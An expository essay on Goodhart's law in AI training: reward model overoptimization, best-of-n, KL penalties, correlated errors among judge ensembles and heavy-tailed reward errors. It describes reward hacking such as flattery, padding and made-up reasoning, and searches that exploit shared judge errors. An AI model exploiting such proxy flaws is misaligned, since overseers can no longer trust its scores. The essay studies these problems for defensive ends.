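# Whether better measurement can keep up with strong optimization

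## Proxies, optimization pressure and the remedies in dispute

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people or machines start to aim at it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The problem arises wherever someone wants something that is hard to measure and relies on an easier measure instead, as a school does when it relies on grades. Developers of AI systems face a strong form of it because their training methods search very hard for outputs that score highly.

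The *true goal* is what the people setting a task want, and usually nobody measures it directly. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a person or system searches for high proxy scores, or trains towards them. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on the number of questions asked. Learning is the true goal and the number of questions is the proxy. The pressure grows with the share of the grade that depends on this number. A small share might encourage a shy student to speak up, while a large one leads students to ask questions that waste everybody's time.

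*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from AI. A language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small scoring model picked the best answer. Out of ten answers, it picked "A sponge". Out of a hundred, it picked a remark about tornadoes and sharp debris, which it scored 0.90 against the sponge's 0.23. A larger scoring model, which stood in for the true goal, scored the sponge 0.48 and the tornado remark −0.34. Padded answers, flattery of the user and made-up reasoning are more familiar forms of the same failure, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists all three as ways that proxy and true reward diverge.

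Some remedies focus on the measure, such as combining several measures, scoring cautiously, keeping the measure secret, or replacing it when it fails. People disagree about whether a better measure would remain a good guide however hard a system optimizes, or would fail in the same way once the optimization pressure is higher.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose a manager estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose also that the estimates are unbiased, so that the error on any given option is zero on average. The manager should still expect to be disappointed, for the following reasons:

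1. Each estimate is a true value plus an error, and the error may be positive or negative.
2. An option can come out on top because its true value is high, because its error is high, or both.
3. Picking the top estimate therefore favours options with positive errors.
4. With more options there are more chances for a large positive error, so the overstatement grows.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures for options that are all worth the same, with independent and normally distributed errors. In this case, the amount by which the top estimate overstates its option's value grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat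 It*, an online essay, gives a figure of about two for 30 options.

The general proof compares the option with the highest estimate to the option that is truly best. The first has at least as high an estimate and at most as high a true value, so its overstatement is at least as large. The truly best option's overstatement averages zero, because errors in the estimates don't affect which option is truly best. The overstatement of the option chosen for its high estimate must therefore average zero or more.

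The disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. When the true values lie far apart, the best option usually wins on merit and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation of this pattern, and the pattern still held. The textbook remedy is to pull every estimate towards its prior expectation, and to pull noisier estimates further, which can change which option wins. This requires a trustworthy prior expectation, however, and Ben-Haim asks where it would come from.

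The optimizer's curse belongs to a larger group of failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes matters into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: whoever uses the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal.
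- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, causes the breakdown.

The optimizer's curse is regressional, and in its simplest form it is fairly harmless. Let the proxy be the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then the expected true value, given a proxy score, is that score multiplied by

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

If the noise varies as much as the true value does, the multiplier is one half. Only half of every apparent gain is real, but a higher proxy score still means a higher true value on average. Under these assumptions, more optimization pressure never does harm. If the true value falls, the cause must be a different kind of Goodhart failure or noise of a different shape, such as rare but very large errors.

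### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

For language models, the proxy is often a *reward model*. People choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Developers then train a model to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. Developers want this model because it can score millions of answers that no person will read, and its errors matter for the same reason.

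The simplest way to use it is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This is the same as the manager's problem, with answers in place of options and scores in place of estimates. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, in many small steps, so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

Researchers usually express optimization pressure as *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the optimized model has moved from the model it started as. To calculate it, they sample answers from the optimized model, divide each answer's new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, which gives a figure in nats. A divergence of 4 nats means that a typical answer from the optimized model is about 55 times as probable as before (e⁴ ≈ 55).

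For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n this is close to log n − 1, so each extra nat requires nearly three times as many candidates. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes the formula as a bound on the divergence, so candidate counts calculated from it are approximate.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required a much larger divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

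### How the true goal rises and then falls

Measuring the downturn takes a very large number of reliable judgements, and human judgements are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how the quality of the answers had actually changed.

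The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Gold scores start from zero at the initial model, and a and b are constants for a given proxy. Roughly, a is the rate of early improvement and b is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in a to regressional Goodhart and b mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which answers drift away from the kind the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller b. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000 candidates (about 10 nats), which is decent evidence for the formula's shape within that range.

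If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. If a remedy halves b, the peak moves to d = 4, which corresponds to 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates.

| d | KL (nats) | Candidates, roughly | Gold score, b = 0.25 | Gold score, b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
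| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 36 | 12 quadrillion | −3.00 | 1.50 |

Halving b doubles the best attainable gold score and multiplies the number of candidates at the peak by about 160,000. This removes the problem for anyone who never draws more than a few thousand candidates, but the second curve still turns down past its peak. Reinforcement learning behaves similarly. Its peak is at log d = a/b − 1, so cutting b moves the turning point even further. The 16-nat and 36-nat rows lie beyond anything Gao and colleagues tested, so they are more illustrations of the formula than predictions of experimental results.

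Later work has found the same rise and fall in performance with training methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Performance rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. When the limit on divergence was loose, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The exception was the largest model, which showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

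More preference data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fitted about as well. Taken at face value, the square-root rule means that doubling the peak gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power. The paper's theory also explains the square root in d. If the true quality of answers is normally distributed, a budget of K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the proxy.

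All of these experiments share a weakness because the gold score is itself only a proxy for what people want. In the riddle experiment, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the gold model rated it slightly above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want. It also leaves out adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. They warn that the curves might not hold for models that could.

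### Remedies for the measure and limits on the optimizer

Four remedies change the proxy or the way people use it.

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several proxies into a single score. If one proxy gives an answer too high a score, the others may not, but errors that all the proxies share will remain.

A *pessimistic score* lowers an answer's score when the proxy's estimate is uncertain, for example by taking the lowest score in an ensemble. This directly targets the optimizer's curse, because the answers with the most uncertain scores are the most likely to be overestimated.

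*Secrecy* means hiding the content, timing or weights of a measure from whoever is being measured, sometimes by randomizing these details. Manheim expects it to become less effective with repeated use, because people can infer the measure from the rewards.

*Revision* means replacing or retraining a proxy after it has failed. It works only if somebody notices the failure and people can recover from it.

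Limits on the optimizer leave the proxy unchanged and restrict how strongly it is optimized. Examples are a cap on the number of candidates, an early end to training, and a target that only has to be met. The most common limit in training language models is a penalty on KL divergence. Measurement-side remedies try to change the curve relating optimization to true performance, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments this penalty only selected a point on the curve, as stopping early does. They thought the finding might depend on their training settings.

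There is a theoretical case that limits are unavoidable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a very capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make such an objective safe. Random or simple behaviour does no great harm in its model, and restricting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe while still giving valuable results. The strength of this case depends on whether the paper's conditions resemble the real world. The argument also does not cover objectives that are revised over time.

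### Lasting protection and delay

A measurement-side remedy gives *lasting protection* if performance on the true goal never falls as optimization pressure increases without limit, though it may level off. It gives *delay* if performance still falls, but only under stronger optimization. Delay can be very valuable, as the 24 million candidates suggest, but anyone who relies on it needs to know roughly where the new turning point is.

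In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as the number of candidates grows or has exactly one turning point. It can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. If it has risen and then fallen, adding more candidates will not make it recover. A fixed ensemble produces a single combined score, so the theorem should apply to it as well.

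In Gao's best-of-n formula, any b above zero gives a turning point, so a remedy that shrinks b can only delay it. Lasting protection would require b to be zero, or a curve of some other shape. At least one such curve exists in theory. The proofs of Aouad and colleagues imply that if every answer's proxy score equals its expected true reward given all the preference data, optimizing harder against this proxy cannot lower the true reward on average. The gain levels off when the information in the data runs out. But computing such a score requires a correct prior over true rewards, as did the cure for the optimizer's curse, and a reward model trained in the ordinary way may not have one.

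Experiments can show that a remedy at best delays the downturn, but they can't show that it prevents one. If the curve is still rising at the last point tested, the remedy may have removed the turning point or only moved it beyond the tested range.

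## What combining several measures removes and what it leaves

How much an ensemble helps depends on how much error its members share. The members, or judges, can be reward models or language models prompted to grade answers, and most ensembles average their scores.

### Private and shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider a case in which judge j's error on an answer has two parts:

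e_j = c + u_j

The shared part, c, is the same for all J judges. They might all overrate confident answers, for example. The private part, u_j, is independent from one judge to the next. Both parts vary from answer to answer and average zero. (A judge that is equally generous to every answer doesn't affect which answer wins, so constant errors don't matter here.)

Averaging the scores leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the private part by J. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's error and ρ the correlation between two judges' errors. The shared part then makes up a fraction ρ of σ² and the private part makes up the rest, so

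variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The formula also holds when errors are more correlated for some pairs of judges than for others, as long as every judge's errors have the same variance and ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

With independent judges the variance would be σ²/J. We can therefore ask how many independent judges would be as good as the actual panel, which gives the *effective number* of judges:

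J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The statistician Leslie Kish published the same correction for survey samples in 1965. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Average error correlation ρ | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | No limit on judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
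| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

### How many votes a real panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong when it differed from the majority label.

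The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. Five judges were worth 1.96, so the last four added very little.

The overlap also appeared in the raw results. On 51 of the pairs, all nine models were wrong, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

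In Kohli's simulation, the judges' difficulty with the same pairs explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division of the pairs. Ambiguous human judgments don't fully explain it either, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The figures for three other tasks were between 2.0 and 2.5. Rewording the prompt had little effect, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. More sophisticated voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, except for one unstable method that did better on one task but worse than a simple majority on another.

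The effective number can still make a panel look more reliable than it is, because average correlation poorly predicts how often every judge fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports on 15 frontier models that were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions. Their average error correlation was 0.46, but a standard statistical model would need a correlation of 0.88 to produce that many joint failures. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 16 such failures, but the gap persisted with only one model per developer.

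*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) constructs a more extreme case by altering the answer key so that judges with a similar bias towards one answer position tended to fail together. The correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of votes this implies rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the panel's decisions became less reliable. This matters for optimization because a search for high scores leads towards answers that all the judges overrate, even if such answers are ordinarily rare.

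### How far a search can exploit the average

Afrin and Shihab connect the variance of the average to optimization pressure. Suppose someone uses the average score for best-of-n with K candidates. Let v be the variance of the average error, and suppose that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. (Heavier tails change the picture a great deal.) The expected overstatement is then at most

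√(2v·log K).

The proof is short:

1. The error on the chosen answer is at most the largest error among the K candidates.
2. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the K exponentials of λ times each error.
3. Each of these exponentials averages at most e^(λ²v/2). It follows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
4. This expression is smallest when λ = √(2·log K / v), and its value there is √(2v·log K).

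The bound is loose for small K. With ten candidates and a standard deviation of one, it limits the overstatement to 2.15, while the optimizer's curse figure for ten equally good options is 1.54. The largest error gets proportionally closer to the bound as K grows if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

We can now compare a panel with a single judge. Averaging replaces σ² with σ² divided by the effective number of judges. The two bounds are therefore equal when

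log K(panel) = effective number × log K(single),

or, in other words, when K(panel) is K(single) raised to the power of the effective number. If a single judge reaches some bound at 100 candidates, Kohli's nine-judge panel reaches it at 100^2.18, or about 23,000. In terms of KL divergence, that is a move from about 3.6 nats to about 9. Nine independent judges would have reached it at 100⁹, which is a billion billion candidates. An unlimited number of judges as alike as Kohli's would reach it at about 130,000.

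The benefit of a panel is large but limited. Averaging multiplies the logarithm of the allowed number of candidates by at most 1/ρ, and the bound keeps growing after that. Going from nine judges to infinitely many increases the allowed number of candidates less than sixfold.

The example is only a rough guide, for two reasons. Kohli measured correlation across questions, whereas the theorem requires the correlation across answers to the same question. The example also concerns overstatement, which can grow while true quality is still rising, as it does in regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise. Afrin and Shihab bound the loss in quality relative to the best available candidate at 2√(2v·log K), but this bound doesn't show where true quality starts to fall. Finding that point requires experiments that optimize against an ensemble and measure true quality separately.

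### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

Disagreement among judges, which developers often treat as a warning sign, reveals private error but not shared error. In Afrin and Shihab's model, the expected spread of the scores around their average is Var(u)·(J − 1)/J. The shared part c doesn't appear in this expression because it moves every score by the same amount.

Afrin and Shihab give a simple proof that no other calculation on the scores can do better. Suppose every judge gives confident answers one extra point. Either confidence is worthless and all the judges are wrong, or confidence makes an answer one point better and all the judges are right. The scores are identical in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires outside information about quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an *anchor*, or assumptions about how the errors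 arise.

An anchor has errors of its own. If it underrates an answer, every judge appears to have overrated that answer. The anchor's noise therefore looks like shared error, and the estimate of v is too high by the variance of that noise. Two anchors solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Calculating the judges' errors against each anchor separately, then taking the covariance between the two sets of results, removes the anchors' noise from the estimate. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a single noisy anchor gave estimates of up to 1.63, while two anchors gave 0.62.

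Finding two such anchors is harder outside a simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation is discouraging because people most need learned judges for open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answers.

Logic can sometimes replace an anchor. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody needs to know which claim is true. This method certified between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers. In the rest, at least one model consistently accepted the false claim and rejected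 the true one, which the method can't distinguish from being right. The method also needs claims with a clear opposite, so it is hard to see how it would apply to judging essays.

### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab also tested real panels on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. They formed all 31 possible panels from five reward models. A small language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 320 problems. The researchers used 200 of the problems to fit and calibrate their methods and kept the other 120 for the final test.

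With 32 candidates, panels of five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). They also overstated the chosen answer's quality by 0.107 less, on a scale where a correct answer counts as one (0.080 to 0.139). The reduction in overstatement is much clearer than the improvement in the answers. The plain average of all five judges' scores picked a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, though about 37% had a correct candidate. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest one, made detectably better or worse choices than the plain average.

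The audit is weak evidence about strong optimization because it stopped at 32 candidates and used only one task and one answer-writing model. That model solved only 3% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to find. The researchers also tried to use their theory to guarantee a limit on the overstatement for this task. The limit was valid but useless with the 80 problems available for estimating it, and they calculate that a useful one would require around 100,000 pairs of answers.

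An earlier test in the same paper used open-ended scoring, with a separate reward model as the anchor. In that test, a panel of four judges from three model families was equivalent to only about 1.5 judges. Noise in the anchor may have lowered this figure.

### Training against an average that is biased

Best-of-n only selects among answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) studies training a language model against an ensemble. It assumes that one process produces many reward models independently, as repeated training runs with different random seeds would. The language model then maximizes the reward models' average score minus a penalty of λ times the KL divergence.

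As the number of reward models grows, the trained model's true reward approaches what it would be if the model were trained against the long-run average of the reward models that the process produces. The gap shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of reward models, so halving it takes about four times as many. If the long-run average is correct, the ensemble leads to the best possible result for the given penalty. If the average is biased, the ensemble leads to the model that the bias favours, and adding more reward models only brings the result closer to that model.

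The strength of the penalty, λ, determines how much a shared error matters. A perfectly optimized model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the whole ensemble overrates an answer by one point, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of e^(1/λ), however many reward models the ensemble contains. This factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, about 55 when λ is 0.25, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

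Weakening the penalty can also make private errors harder to remove. In the proof's worst case, the gap includes a factor that grows exponentially as λ shrinks, so a developer may need many more reward models to stay equally close to the limit.

The theorem describes perfect optimization. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles. In their other tests, best-of-n came close to the theoretical optimum, but the common training methods fell well short of it. Regardless of these limits, adding reward models from the same process gives a better estimate of the average score that such models would give, and that average may be wrong.

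### Whether better models make more similar errors

If errors became less alike as models improved, the ceiling of 1/ρ would rise over time. Most of the evidence points the other way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but accuracy was a stronger predictor. In the regression for the first leaderboard, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 percentage points more often, while sharing a company added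 about 2 points.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a different measure. This measure takes the rate at which two models agree, subtracts the rate that their accuracies alone would produce, and divides by the largest possible excess. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. They also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A search against such a judge would start with a shared weakness to exploit.

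Both papers compare models of different ability at about the same time, which isn't quite the same as following models as they improve. In more recent results from Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of answers correctly on a benchmark for judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and was equivalent to between three and four independent judges.

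Some of this similarity may come from wrong labels in the answer key. Accurate judges all tend to disagree with a wrong label, and this counts as a shared error. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that each judge independently makes a mistake on 4% of the pairs. The judges would appear to be about 92% accurate with an error correlation of about 0.46, even though their actual mistakes are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for their small models, but those models make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels have little effect. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may prefer them for that reason. The trend towards similar errors is probably real, but the figures for the most accurate judges are likely to be too high.

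### What could make judges more independent

Choosing judges from different developers helps only modestly. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs of judges were all from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity and found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the share rose slightly.

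The arithmetic explains why. If each judge accepts a fraction p of false claims, both accept the same one with probability

p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

When two judges are each wrong 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases where both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. Adding a judge that is different but less accurate can easily make the panel worse.

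Mixing strong and weak models shows the same tension. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models. This doubled the panel's effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models from different developers did better on their own, at 93.3%.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to find a better way to choose which models to combine. They measured how well two models' responses compress together in a file-compression program, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Responses with a similar structure compress better together. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than groups of similar ability. Choosing models whose answers differed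 in meaning didn't help once this structural difference was held constant. The gain is modest, but the method requires no labelled data.

Judges that aren't language models may offer more independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier work that found around 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The people and the models answered different questions, so the comparison is approximate. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That estimate favours people because Kohli defined the right answer as the one that most people gave. An error shared by most people would have counted as correct, and a reward model trained on human preferences could learn the same error.

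## Rare large errors and unlimited optimization

Some imperfect proxies remain useful however hard a system optimizes for them, while others eventually give no real gain. The outcome depends on how common very large errors are and whether they fall mostly on bad answers. Afrin and Shihab's bound for panels assumes that very large errors are rare.

### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the heights of two strangers add up to 4 metres. Both are probably about 2 metres tall, because one person of 2.3 metres is much rarer than two people of 2 metres. If the fortunes of two strangers add up to $2 billion, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it. Heights have a *light tail* and fortunes have a *heavy tail*.

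A proxy score is the sum of an answer's true value and an error. If both have tails like a normal distribution's, an extreme score usually reflects a high true value as well as a large error. If only the error has a heavy tail, an extreme score almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary answer.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k. Errors above 100 are a hundred times rarer than errors above 10 if this chance is t^(−2), but about 10³⁹ times rarer if it is e^(−t).

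### What heavy tails do to a KL limit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a limit on KL divergence gives no protection when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Some altered model will have an average proxy reward as high as you like and a divergence as small as you like. To raise the average by 10, for example:

1. Pick a very high threshold t.
2. Change the model so that a share 10/t of its answers score above t, and leave it otherwise unchanged.
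3. These answers add at least about 10 to the average, because 10/t times t is 10.
4. The divergence is about (10/t)·log((10/t)/p), where p is the original chance of scoring above t.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Divergence if p = t^(−2) | Divergence if p = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 nats | 10 nats |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.00016 nats | 10 nats |

As the threshold rises, the required divergence from the original model falls towards zero if the error is heavy-tailed, but not if it is light-tailed. A model with almost no divergence gives almost the same answers as the original, so the average true value barely changes if true value is light-tailed.

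The result for light tails is much more encouraging. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. A perfectly optimized model multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is again the strength of the penalty. This factor splits into e^(true value/λ) and e^(error/λ), and because the error is independent of the true value, the second part has no effect on how good the answers are. The model therefore does as well as if it had trained on the true goal with the same penalty, though its KL divergence is larger because it also favors answers with higher errors. With a heavy-tailed error the argument fails, because e^(error/λ) has an infinite average and no optimal model exists.

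The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They worry more about a fixed cap on divergence, arguing informally that once the proxy reward is large, training under the cap would sacrifice real quality to make rare errors more extreme.

This trick doesn't fully work with best-of-n, which makes no answer more than n times as probable as before. The tails of the error distribution still determine the result as n grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where true values have an upper limit and errors are independent. As the number of candidates grows, the average true value of the selected answer approaches its maximum if errors are normal, rises to a plateau if they follow a Laplace distribution (exponential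 tails on both sides), and eventually returns to its starting level if they are heavy-tailed, as with power laws. With normal or Laplace errors, adding candidates never lowers the average true value, so even a single judge gives lasting protection.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller reward model's scores for random strings. It was unclear whether the larger reward model's scores for random strings were also roughly normal, partly because of one outlier.

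Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for attacking chatbots. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is decent evidence that these two reward models have light tails, though no search can cover every possible string.

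In the more recent *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they find heavier tails under attack. They trained a small language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it raw token codes without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the reward model's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's. A second reward model's rating of the same answers rose and then fell. The set-up is artificial, but the result suggests that a tail that is light at the start of training may become heavier.

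In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the tail heavy by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. This kept the answers in the same order, but under a KL penalty the quality of the trained model rose and then collapsed. When they kept the same proxy but limited the optimizer with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does, quality levelled off instead.

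Tails can also differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated them for 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each and found a wide range. But they call a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to the maximum, so we can infer little about rare large errors from their estimates.

No finite sample can rule out a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues proved that if two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of answers, their results with n candidates differ by at most nδ times the range of true values. A fault in the top 0.01% can therefore change the result by at most 1% of the range at 100 candidates, but it may determine most of the result at 100,000. In their simulations, best-of-n with one mildly heavy-tailed error was still improving at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually get worse.

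### Averages, minimums and a shared heavy tail

Suppose that each judge overrates an answer by more than t with probability t^(−a), and that the judges' errors are independent. An average of J judges is wrong by more than t if their errors add up to more than Jt. As with the two fortunes, one judge usually accounts for nearly all of a very large total, so the chance is about

J·(Jt)^(−a) = J^(1−a)·t^(−a).

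The minimum is wrong by more than t only if every judge is, which has probability

(t^(−a))^J = t^(−aJ).

With a = 2 and five judges, this gives:

| Score used | Chance of an error above 10 | Error to expect once in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Average of five | about 1 in 500 | about 450 |
| Minimum of five | 1 in 10 billion | 4 |

The figures for the average are slightly too low because they ignore the other judges' smaller errors. Averaging makes large errors rarer by a constant factor but leaves the exponent at a, while taking the minimum raises the exponent to aJ. The minimum is therefore far better than the average for heavy-tailed private errors.

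It still only delays the problem. A power law with an exponent of 10 has a heavy tail, so if the true value has a light tail, the real gain disappears as optimization increases without limit. But the delay may be long enough that nobody ever optimizes that far.

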